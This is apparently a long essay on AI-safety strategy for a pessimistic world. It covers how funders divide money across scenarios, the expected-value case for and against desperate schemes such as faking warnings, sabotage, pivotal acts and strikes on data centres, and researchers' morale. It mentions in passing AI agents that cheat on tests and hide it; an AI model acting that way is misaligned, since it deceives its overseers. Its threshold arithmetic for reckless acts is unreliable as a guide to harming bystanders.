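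Funders have other reasons to refuse. Some commenters on *New cause area* objected that discussing genetic enhancement damages the reputation of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others), especially in its work in poorer countries. A funder that also pays for health programmes there could lose more than the money it spends on a controversial grant. Another commenter thought that time was the biggest obstacle and that working directly on alignment was more promising, but would still set aside some money for amplification as a hedge. Setting aside some money seems about right for a funder that isn't nearly certain of early AGI, though diminishing returns are a better reason than hedging.

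### What AI companies and their funders have done

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early example of a company planning explicitly for different levels of difficulty. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely enough for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In its intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

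The company planned different work for each scenario. If alignment proved easy, the company might move towards helping governments with the social effects of AI. For the easier intermediate cases, it expected to make progress by improving methods such as Constitutional AI, in which an AI system learns to judge its answers against written principles. For the harder ones, its best hope was interpretability. In the pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn others. If the situation was nearly that bad, it might call for a halt to AI progress while safety research continued.

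Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, because it thought safety research was most likely to make a large difference there. The p(1 − p) rule leads to the same choice. But the company didn't say how likely it thought each scenario was, so outsiders can't tell whether its spending matched its beliefs. It also makes money from building more capable AI, so it has a reason to prefer scenarios in which that work is safe enough to continue.

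One of its top priorities was to find out which scenario it was in. This knowledge can be worth a lot. In the earlier example, a sole funder spends $86 million on current methods and $14 million on new approaches. If it knew for certain which model was right before spending anything, it could put all the money into the work that helps. Under the same assumptions, having $100 million and this knowledge would be as good as having about $150 million without it.

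No real test would be that informative. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI existed, and said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary. By September 2026 its chief executive was calling for slower AI development, which goes part of the way toward what the company had said it would do in a nearly pessimistic scenario.

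OpenAI has funded some research that might help in harder worlds. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That brought the fund to more than £27 million. Its projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million each, in fields from cryptography to game theory. OpenAI wanted to back ideas that would still be useful if today's leading methods stopped working for larger AI systems. Hard worlds call for such ideas, and small grants in many fields are a sensible way to look for them.

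Much larger sums come from private donors. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among those who pay for research on whether AI could threaten humanity. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That total covers all their causes. Global health has received the largest share of their giving so far, but they are increasing their grants for AI safety. They still have more than $20 billion to give.

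Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, distributes much of their money. It funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the July break-in, and Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is almost five times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. For comparison, MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025.

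Coefficient Giving is also looking for neglected work. Its *Project Tailwind* (September 2026) invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This partly answers TsviBT's complaint that nobody checks for gaps, but the invitation will suit a gap that a new organisation can fill in two years better than one that takes twenty.

Stan also reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. If anything like that amount arrives, people who know how to use money will soon be much scarcer than money. A funder who expects this should spend more now on things that later money can't buy quickly, such as training researchers and starting slow experiments. If somebody would fund reprogenetics in 2029 anyway, the funder should value a 2026 grant for bringing it forward by at most three years.

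AI companies' shares are also likely to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly and there is least time to spend the money well. Donors who hold such shares would also lose money if a campaign to halt AI succeeded. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit. Tuna told Forbes India that this was partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can't get richer from Anthropic's success now, but the amount they can give away still depends on it.

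## Desperate measures and moral limits

A researcher who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving might wonder whether lie detectors and treaty campaigns are drastic enough. If everyone will probably die anyway, she may feel she has nothing to lose by reckless acts such as deceiving the public or sabotaging a company's computers. Part of this reasoning is sound and familiar from sports.

### Why a losing side should take risks

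An American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns. Its opponents will let it make short, safe passes, which might bring one or two touchdowns. Its only real hope is to throw long passes, although nearly all of them fail.

*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) compares three football plays. A run gains 3 yards and works 90% of the time, a short pass gains 10 yards and works 25% of the time, and a Hail Mary, a long pass, gains 50 yards and works 2% of the time. The table applies these figures to a team that has ten plays left and chooses the same play every time.

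| Play | Average gain per play | Chance of gaining 20 yards | Chance of gaining 50 yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2.7 yards | 98.7% | 0% |
| Short pass | 2.5 yards | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Hail Mary | 1 yard | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The Hail Mary has by far the worst average. But a team that needs 50 yards is more than twice as likely to get them with a Hail Mary as with short passes, and ten runs can't gain more than 30 yards.

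The losing team benefits when results vary more widely. For a longer game, Skinner recommends the strategy with the highest value of *Z*, which is the team's expected lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead (a measure of how widely it varies around its average). Suppose a team expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Its *Z* is −1 and it has a 16% chance of winning. If a riskier strategy makes it lose by 12 points on average but raises the standard deviation to 16, *Z* rises to −0.75 and the chance of winning to 23%. A team that expects to win by 10 should avoid the same change in strategy, because it would cut its chance of winning from 84% to 69%.

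Football coaches often gamble less than this rule recommends, and they have some good reasons, such as protecting their best players from injury and looking competent enough to keep their jobs. Extinction would leave nothing to save for later, so the case for gambling looks even stronger there. But a coach knows the score, while people disagree about whether humanity is far behind or slightly ahead.

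### The price of a failed gamble

Suppose humanity's chance of survival is *b*, and a scheme has a chance *s* of saving humanity outright. If the scheme fails, it cuts humanity's chance from *b* to *b*/2, perhaps by discrediting everyone who works on the problem. Humanity's chance with the scheme is *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*/2, which is higher than *b* only if *s* is greater than *b*/(2 − *b*).

The table gives the lowest worthwhile value of *s* for this case and for two others, one where a failed scheme does less damage and one where it does more.

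| Humanity's chance without the scheme | Failure cuts it by a tenth | Failure halves it | Failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.52% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 1% |

Suppose a reckless scheme would guarantee humanity's survival if it worked and halve humanity's chance of survival if it failed. If that chance is 50% to begin with, the scheme needs a more than one in three chance of working to improve the odds. About one in 200 is enough if the starting chance is 1%. Pessimism therefore favours gambles, and a pessimist is wrong to dismiss every reckless scheme because it will probably fail.

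She has to estimate both *b* and *s*, and desperate people are bad at both. A scheme with a 2% chance of success raises humanity's chance to about 2.5% if *b* is 1%, but lowers it to 6.9% if *b* is 10%. She also shouldn't take *b* from her favourite model alone. The funder who was torn between an optimistic and a pessimistic model had an overall *b* of 12.8%, and so should require *s* to be at least 6.8%, nearly fourteen times the minimum if *b* were the pessimistic model's 1%.

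Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on dying with dignity gives a harsh rule of thumb for judging a scheme's chance of success in a complicated, untested field. If the scheme looks 40% likely to work, he gives it no chance in real life. If it looks certain to work even to him, he gives it perhaps 50%. He discounts the odds this way because he expects most surprises to be bad.

Nobody has measured how far people overrate such schemes, and taking the zero literally would rule out much worthwhile research. A smaller discount can still change the decision. If a scheme looks 40% likely to work and its inventor divides that by a hundred, *s* is 0.4%, which is too low to justify trying it even when *b* is 1% and failure halves it.

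Yudkowsky also thinks that harebrained schemes usually do active harm. Their inventors tend to answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, which is a poor way to find out what could go wrong. The schemes also take people and money away from work that might prepare humanity to use unexpected good luck. The damage compounds, so ten failed schemes that each halve humanity's chance of survival would reduce it from 1% to about 0.001%.

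### Exaggerating to the public

Most researchers will never be able to sabotage anything, but many will have a chance to exaggerate their findings. Suppose the researcher's lie detector shows that a company's AI agents cheat on tests and conceal it. She could publish that, or falsely claim that she caught them planning to kill people, which might frighten a government into stopping AI development.

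Suppose *b* is 1%, and she gives the false announcement a 1% chance of saving humanity. If it fails, somebody exposes it and humanity's remaining chance halves. The announcement then raises humanity's chance from 1% to about 1.5%, which is better than doing nothing. But if the honest report has a 0.7% chance of saving humanity and does no damage when it fails, it raises humanity's chance to about 1.7%, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to work.

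A pessimist who expects everyone to die can say so on television without exaggerating, as long as she doesn't imply that she has measured the probability or leave out that most AI researchers give a much lower one.

Yudkowsky's essay discusses the opposite lie, telling people that there is plenty of hope in order to keep them calm and gain resources. His main objection applies to both lies. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate with others or among themselves. If real hope appeared, they would need people to believe them. A researcher who had lied about the cheating agents would struggle to convince people, two years later, that she had found an agent that really was planning to kill people. Her colleagues would also have trouble being believed, since few members of the public can tell one AI safety researcher from another.

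His other objection is that people shouldn't give up their ethics for a plan that will fail anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he writes. This is persuasive, but it depends on the plan failing. He admits that there might be something to argue about if breaking the rules would actually save the world, and says only that no extreme, unethical action would. The argument therefore gives someone with more faith in her own plan no reason to hold back.

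If the lie were sure to work and nothing more honest would do, it seems hard to deny that it would be justified. Philosophers who write about harming people to prevent something worse often allow a "lesser-evil justification". In the standard example, a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people even though it will kill one person on another track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) stresses that a slightly better outcome overall isn't enough. The person on the track still has a right not to be killed, so the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think the victim is owed compensation. Saving eight billion lives by deceiving a few governments would easily meet this standard.

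In practice, no lie is certain to work. The researcher can know only that she feels sure, so for *s* she should use the success rate of people who have felt equally sure about breaking a rule to prevent a disaster. If one in a thousand of them was right, *s* is 0.1%, well below the 0.5% she needs. She would also be wise to decide in advance whether to lie, since her judgment will be worst when she is frightened. She can then stay honest even when she expects a lie to work.

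### Pivotal acts

A much bigger gamble is the pivotal act, a single action by one group that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. People usually imagine a company that builds a safe AGI before anyone else and uses it to shut down all other AI projects by force. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used for training AI. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop others from destroying the world.

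Critch (2022) argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a company would do harm merely by planning a pivotal act. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and other organisations would not want to work with it. As it grew, its employees would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it got a powerful system, it would be under pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves, just when a rash mistake would be most dangerous. Employees also change jobs, so competitors would hear about the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder.

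Critch offers no data for these predictions about how companies behave, but they point to a harm that the threshold calculation leaves out. The calculation counts damage only if the scheme fails, whereas a company that plans a pivotal act for five years makes the race worse throughout that time, even if the act would eventually have worked.

Critch also thinks the usual argument for pivotal acts contains a fallacy. Even if the first safe AGI project must not leave dangerous competitors running, it doesn't follow that the project has to stop them itself. Long before it has AGI, it will probably have other startling capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everyone. He wants humanity to have some way to destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

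One reader defended the pessimists against the charge of fallacy, replying that they had much less hope of persuading global institutions and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

Critch returned to the subject two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he suggested that several states and companies could each build part of a worldwide defence. Some might make the internet more secure, while others designed the pulse devices or installed them in different countries. Yudkowsky responded with hostile questions about who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening because it was vaguer.

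Yudkowsky is right that sharing a plan among many institutions doesn't make it gentle, but it does give more people a chance to spot a mistake. If one country installs a faulty device, the others can still decline to copy it. Yudkowsky's more recent campaign for an international ban also depends on persuading the outsiders Critch had in mind.

### When anyone can act alone

Pivotal acts would be dangerous even if everyone involved were unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person independently estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, a single person who mistakenly judges it beneficial will cause the harm.

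In their example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

One historical case resembles the race to build AI. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

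Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can talk to the others first. If that is impossible or too dangerous, each can estimate the action's value assuming that she is the most enthusiastic about it, since her decision matters only if everyone else has declined. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it looks higher than 1.

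Desperation worsens the unilateralist's curse because a researcher can misjudge both humanity's chance of survival and her scheme's chance of success. If a hundred researchers could each leak a company's secrets or fake a warning, the one who does it will probably be unusually pessimistic about humanity's chances and unusually optimistic about her scheme. If she notices that ninety-nine equally worried people have not tried it, she should take that as evidence against it.

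This is no reason for her to adopt the majority's view of AI or to drop an unpopular research project. If she spends five years on a lie detector that everyone else considers useless, and they are right, she has mostly wasted her own time. The curse matters for actions that affect everyone and are hard to undo, such as publishing a method that makes AI more capable. It also applies when a single refusal can block something good. For example, one country that misjudges a treaty could keep it from coming into force.

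### Violence

Violent schemes injure people and are hard to undo, and one person can carry them out against everyone else's judgement. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish asks whether his advice encourages people to do crazy or violent things, and answers that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". A reader added that people facing doom tend to look for extreme strategies that use up everyone's ability to cooperate without solving the problem.

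Yudkowsky rejects violent schemes for much the same reasons. He calls himself a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending, because he knows that the next proposal to sacrifice ethics won't save it either. He doesn't promise always to be nice by other people's definitions, but he mostly expects to be, since he sees no other options worth taking. Some of his self-described fans worry him more, and he says he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows.

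He does accept force by governments. In his 2023 TIME article, he wrote that countries enforcing a halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. One reader thought this reasonable for somebody who puts the chance of doom above 99% and insane for somebody who puts it below 20%. Another thought a 15% risk of extinction would be enough to justify it. Governments can at least try diplomacy and sanctions first and announce beforehand what they will do. But they also have to estimate *b* and *s*, and their mistakes would harm the people they bomb.

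### Resisting without hope

Philosophers have considered a version of this problem for people under attack. Daniel Statman's example is Wayne, who is surrounded by a gang that wants to kill him. He has a few bullets left and could shoot one or two of the attackers, but the rest will certainly kill him. Most accounts of self-defence allow a person to harm an attacker only if doing so is necessary to prevent the attack. Shooting can't prevent this one, so it seems Wayne must let the gang kill him. Statman finds this conclusion absurd.

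Statman suggests that although Wayne can't save his life, he can still defend his honour by fighting back against the gang, which is treating him as though he didn't matter. Others have proposed that hopeless resistance is justified as a protest, or because the attackers deserve it. Critics doubt that honour can justify so much. According to *Honorable Survivors*, a feminist reply to Statman, Joseph Bowen showed that justifications based on honour would permit too much defensive harm.

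The same question comes up for countries. Just-war theory, the traditional body of thought about when war is permissible, holds that a country shouldn't fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Lang points out in *Against the Odds* (2024) that this seems to favor bullies, because the stronger the invader is, the harder it becomes to justify resisting. He still thinks the condition makes sense because of who bears the risk. A cornered man who fights a stronger attacker risks mainly himself, and people admire his courage. A government that fights a hopeless war orders soldiers to die for nothing and endangers civilians who may never have agreed to it. Lang sees no objection in principle to Ukraine's resistance to Russia, but he thinks its leaders have to take those casualties into account.

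Lang's distinction is useful for researchers. Someone who devotes her own career to an alignment method with one chance in 10,000 of working is like the cornered man. She might do more good elsewhere, but she doesn't need a reasonable prospect of success to be allowed to try. If she fakes a warning or sabotages a data centre, she is more like the government, because other people will suffer if she fails and she hasn't asked for their consent.

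Very low odds can help a scheme of this second kind pass the expected-value test, but they also make it harder to claim a "reasonable prospect" of success. Suppose that *b* is 1% and that a scheme has a 0.6% chance of success but halves *b* if it fails. It passes the expected-value test, adding about 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, or nearly eight million expected lives. It also has a 99.4% chance of harming people for nothing, so it has no reasonable prospect of success in any ordinary sense. The number of lives at stake is a reason to accept lower odds than a general should, especially if the harm is small. But the scheme must still be necessary, a test the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates by comparing two cases. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, killing him may well count as necessary.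 If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, perhaps it doesn't. The faked warning, with a 1% chance against 0.7% for the honest report, is much closer to the second case.

The argument from honour applies less well to AI. Wayne may shoot at his attackers, but a failed scheme against AI would mostly hurt bystanders, and defending one's honour doesn't excuse harming them. Honour is also a poor guide to choosing research, since working on a theorem may be as honourable as working on a treaty, even if both are doomed. Yudkowsky's "dignity" sounds like Statman's honour, but he measures it by humanity's log odds of survival. By that measure, firing his last bullets would give Wayne dignity only if it improved his chance of getting out alive.

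## Which attitude keeps people working and thinking clearly

Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. If he is right, a researcher who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival should choose the same project whether she tells herself to die with dignity or to play to her outs. But the words may affect how long she keeps working and how honestly she judges her progress. The dispute is therefore about psychology, and arguing about the odds of survival can't settle it.

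### The case for a goal within reach

Yudkowsky wants to prevent both despair and self-deception. A researcher who needs to expect victory to keep working will be tempted to assume whatever makes victory look possible. She might assume that AI companies will use her lie detector, that it will work on much stronger systems, and that those systems are fifteen years away. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the others, she is planning for a future with a 0.8% chance. A reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can make this kind of assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

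If a researcher's goal is only to improve humanity's log odds of survival, she can make progress without expecting to win, so she needs comforting assumptions less. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay found this a relief and said that no longer needing to believe in a plan left more room for creativity. Another reader imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The stakes seem too high to give up, so he keeps making plans that work only if time travel is possible, when he could have invented a flying car.

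### The case against it

Ladish finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. A LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU replied to Yudkowsky that, whatever the best course of action is, aiming for dignity feels like giving up. AI_WAIFU didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and didn't want to survive and then remember having aimed for anything less.

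Some of the disagreement is only about the slogan "death with dignity". Ladish's readers suggested "die fighting with dignity" and "die with honor" instead. People see dignity in dying patients who accept death and stop treatment, but also in those who know the odds and try everything. Yudkowsky plainly meant the second kind, since he rejected calm acceptance.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a deeper objection in April 2022. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed, and imagined his mother starving behind a vault door that professionals had installed. He could look for dignified plans, which might help if the installers had made a mistake, or he could look for plans to get her out. He thought the second search would produce better plans, even dignified ones, and that he could search this way while remembering he would probably fail.

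Turner supported this with an older Yudkowsky essay about the difference between doing something and trying to do it. Someone who only wants to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and say she did her best. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, which defends the dignity goal, accepts the comparison but argues that changing the goal is still better than believing something false.

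Yudkowsky's definition gives no dignity to a plan that has no chance of opening the vault, so a careful person would search for the same plans whichever name they gave the goal. Turner's objection applies to people who judge dignity carelessly, as most people probably do when they are tired. The researcher could more easily persuade herself that any sincere work on AI deception is dignified than that her tool will save everyone, and she might then stop asking whether a company would ever use it.

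Turner also opposed going home to spend the remaining years with family, because nobody would be left to use a lucky breakthrough if one came. He argued that good plans for a doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one, because skills, friends and strong institutions help in both. He would tell newcomers frankly that each of them has little chance of saving the world, and then tell them to master deep learning. He thought he could do this cheerfully because feelings are different from beliefs, so a person can feel strong without expecting things to go well.

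Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews people for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has a different method. She lets herself feel sad about the possible worlds in which nothing she does could help, then acts as if she lives in one where it could (Rodriguez, 2026). This is close to playing to one's outs and has the same weakness. Even if she ignores the other worlds when she needs encouragement, she still has to count them when she chooses a plan.

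Ladish and Turner both limit their claims. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, somewhat confident that his own phrase was useful for people like him, and not very confident that it was better for people in general. Turner wrote that dignity was an unwise aim "for people like me, at least".

Rob Bensinger of MIRI concluded that people should try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them. He thought AI_WAIFU was guarding against lost motivation and Yudkowsky against losing sight of reality, and that both dangers were real. This is good advice, but an attitude's effect on motivation is easier to judge than its effect on accuracy. After a month the researcher will know whether she is working more, but she won't notice if she has become more gullible. She could check by writing down before each test how well she expects her lie detector to do. If her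 predictions start to be too optimistic, her new attitude is making her less accurate.

### What people in the field report

Much of the evidence from AI safety is anecdotal and mixed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said it had finally convinced him to work on alignment, because he saw that he couldn't expect the experts to save the world. Another decided to reorganise his life, and a third said the essay had brought him to tears. Ladish, who had heard from one discouraged researcher, said he didn't know how large the effect was. People who quietly lose interest rarely leave a comment, so they are probably undercounted.

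Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 about a small survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
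| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median person reported six problems. Just over half said such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

These figures are rough. With 80 respondents, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even if the sample were random. Clearer Thinking instead asked for volunteers to answer questions about the psychological challenges of their work, which probably attracted people who faced such challenges. The results also don't separate people working on AI safety from those working on other causes, or pessimists from optimists.

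Still, hopelessness and fear of death, the complaints most closely tied to doom, are at the bottom of the table. The most common ones would be familiar to any ambitious young person in an insecure job. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last a few months and then have to apply for the next one, so longer contracts might do more for their motivation than a better slogan.

Pessimism doesn't stop everyone from working on alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers as a group don't think their field is on track to solve it. But a survey of current researchers leaves out anyone who has already given up.

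Greenberg opposes using fear as a long-term motive. He sees it as an alarm that prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and thinks that years of it damage health and judgement. Therapists often ask people to weigh the evidence for a worry, but that doesn't help much here, because people with this fear have usually done so already and still think the danger is real. Greenberg instead asks them to imagine a dial that controls how afraid they feel. Rodriguez had thought great fear was the right response to a great danger, but found she would turn the dial down a long way, though not to zero.

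Similarly, Greenberg thinks guilt often does produce results, which is why people are afraid to give it up, and suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. Some survey respondents said that starting practical work had itself made them less anxious.

### Evidence from other hard goals

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combines 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. It cites an earlier analysis of 7,241 people, in which wellbeing had a correlation of 0.08 with letting go of unreachable goals and 0.19 with taking up new ones. These links are weak, since letting go would account for less than 1% of the differences in wellbeing and taking up new goals for less than 4%. In another analysis, of 28,145 people, wellbeing had a correlation of 0.32 with a more general readiness to adapt one's aims to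 circumstances, which would account for about 10% of the differences.

Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate, partly because most studies measured everything at one time, so happy people may just find it easier to take up new goals. Results for letting go are also inconsistent. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* found that people who let go more readily had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. *Letting go or giving up?* cites research in which people felt lonely and empty only if they dropped a goal without finding another.

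This gives some support to Yudkowsky's decision to offer a substitute goal, but it doesn't favour his substitute over Ladish's approach. Riddell and colleagues say that people can benefit from taking up a reduced version of the old goal, which resembles dignity, or from looking for another route to the same end, which resembles playing to one's outs.

Two of their other points are awkward for Yudkowsky. People tend to feel worse if they give up on a goal mentally but keep pursuing it, which describes a researcher who has stopped hoping for survival but works for it every day. She might avoid this by caring about dignity instead. But a new goal helps most when people can see themselves making progress, and nobody can observe humanity's log odds of survival. She can see her lie detector catching more lies, so she might do better to take encouragement from that.

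Wellbeing is also different from productivity. Riddell and colleagues report that people who mentally let go of a goal tend to put less effort into it. Reduced effort is fine for a runner whose knee will never recover, but not for someone who has concluded that a 1% chance of saving humanity is worth devoting her career to.

Research on climate change deals more directly with effort. *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* reports an experiment in which one group received information that made climate change seem intractable and another received neutral information. The first group was more reluctant to take climate-friendly action, which the researchers regard as preliminary evidence that fatalism causes inaction. But the participants had only just received the information, whereas an alignment researcher has usually thought about the odds for years and chosen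 the career anyway. The result is therefore better evidence of how the public might react to talk of doom than of how alignment researchers will.

Worry may have a different effect from fatalism. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* cites a study in which people with climate anxiety were twice as likely as others to say they were motivated to change their behaviour. It also cites another study that found no link between climate anxiety and behaviour, so people may well feel motivated and then do nothing.

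Long-serving climate activists are probably the closest comparison to alignment researchers. One of them, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, said that paralysing depression had become a main threat to their movement, so they now train members to cope with it. They ask each person which useful activities give them energy, and which they could keep up for another ten years. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to find hope that leads to action. People interviewed for *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, a Polish study, also kept finding reasons for hope, though they grew more hopeless as they learned about failed efforts to stop climate change.

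But climate activists can partly succeed, since keeping the world a little cooler saves some lives even if they miss their target. If a slightly better alignment method still leaves everyone dead, AI safety researchers don't have that consolation, so they might lose hope where climate activists would keep it.

The researcher's situation resembles serious illness, in which a patient either recovers or doesn't. Greenberg's model for facing extinction is a patient who accepts that he will probably die and does everything he can to improve his chances. Some doctors believe that resignation itself shortens life, but this is hard to establish by watching patients, because those closest to death have the most reason to be resigned. Even if hope did help a patient's body, the researcher's hope can affect an AI system only through her work.

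### Pace, savings and children

Greenberg compares people who work at full intensity all the time with a runner who sprints from the start of a long race. Whether this is a mistake depends on how long they need to keep working. Suppose one researcher does 30% more work a year than her colleague but has a 30% chance of burning out and leaving at the end of each year, while the colleague's chance is 10%. Over ten years, she can expect to do as much work as the colleague would do in 4.2 full years, while the colleague can expect to work 6.5. Over two years, the figures are 2.2 for her and 1.9 for the colleague. The colleague's expected total passes hers in the fourth year.

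Somebody who is sure that superintelligence will arrive within two years has a reason to sprint, as long as exhaustion doesn't impair her judgement. But few people should be that sure, and anyone who keeps sprinting while the expected date moves back will burn out before it arrives.

Some people have also changed their private lives. Nate Soares of MIRI told an interviewer that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Mint. A dollar that earns 5% a year above inflation becomes $4.32 in thirty years. If the saver has a 49% chance of living to spend it, it is worth $2.12 on average, and most people would still save. If the chance is 1%, it is worth four cents. Soares's choice therefore makes sense for someone who thinks their chance of survival is very low, but not for everyone who finds AI frightening. Savings also make it easier to resign from an AI company on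 principle.

Soares has worked on alignment for more than twelve years and says he does everything he can to prevent extinction, so he evidently can keep going without expecting a long life. His example doesn't show how common this is, because reporters interview the people who stayed in the field.

Decisions about children are harder to reverse. Rodriguez says that some people in the field wonder whether to delay or forgo having children because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* gives a first-hand account of becoming a parent while believing that the world was doomed. The father doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence, and his wife wrote to her that they hoped to offer her a good childhood at least. A pessimist can consistently have a child and stop saving for a pension, because a good childhood is worth having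 even if nothing follows it, while a pension is useful only to someone who lives to draw it.

### Who joins, who leaves and what others do

An attitude that suits one researcher may be bad for the field if she spreads it. Suppose that half the people in a field are pessimists, and that 15% of the pessimists and 5% of the optimists leave each year. If nobody joins or changes their mind, the pessimists' share falls from a half to about a quarter in ten years. Anyone surveying the field might then mistake its greater optimism for good news about alignment. A very gloomy public message could have the opposite effect by attracting people who already expect the worst.

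Yudkowsky's message has drawn some people to the problem and put others off. His readers disagreed about whether he was bad at public relations. Some thought far fewer people would have taken the danger seriously without him. Another said their brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed an alarmist and the people around him seemed like a cult. One said he was extremely good at getting attention for the subject but not at getting people to do what he wanted.

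Pessimism has also affected what people fund and attempt. It discouraged funders from supporting TsviBT's slow projects, and until about 2023 it kept MIRI from campaigning for a halt. If MIRI was too pessimistic about governments, its campaign started several years late.

It is harder to find a company that stopped building AI because somebody said everyone was doomed. Warnings may have made OpenAI and Anthropic more willing to pause training in 2026, but nobody can separate that effect from that of the trouble with their own systems.

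MIRI now says in its public warnings that governments can prevent extinction. If people react to AI as they did in the climate experiment, leaving that out would make them less willing to help.
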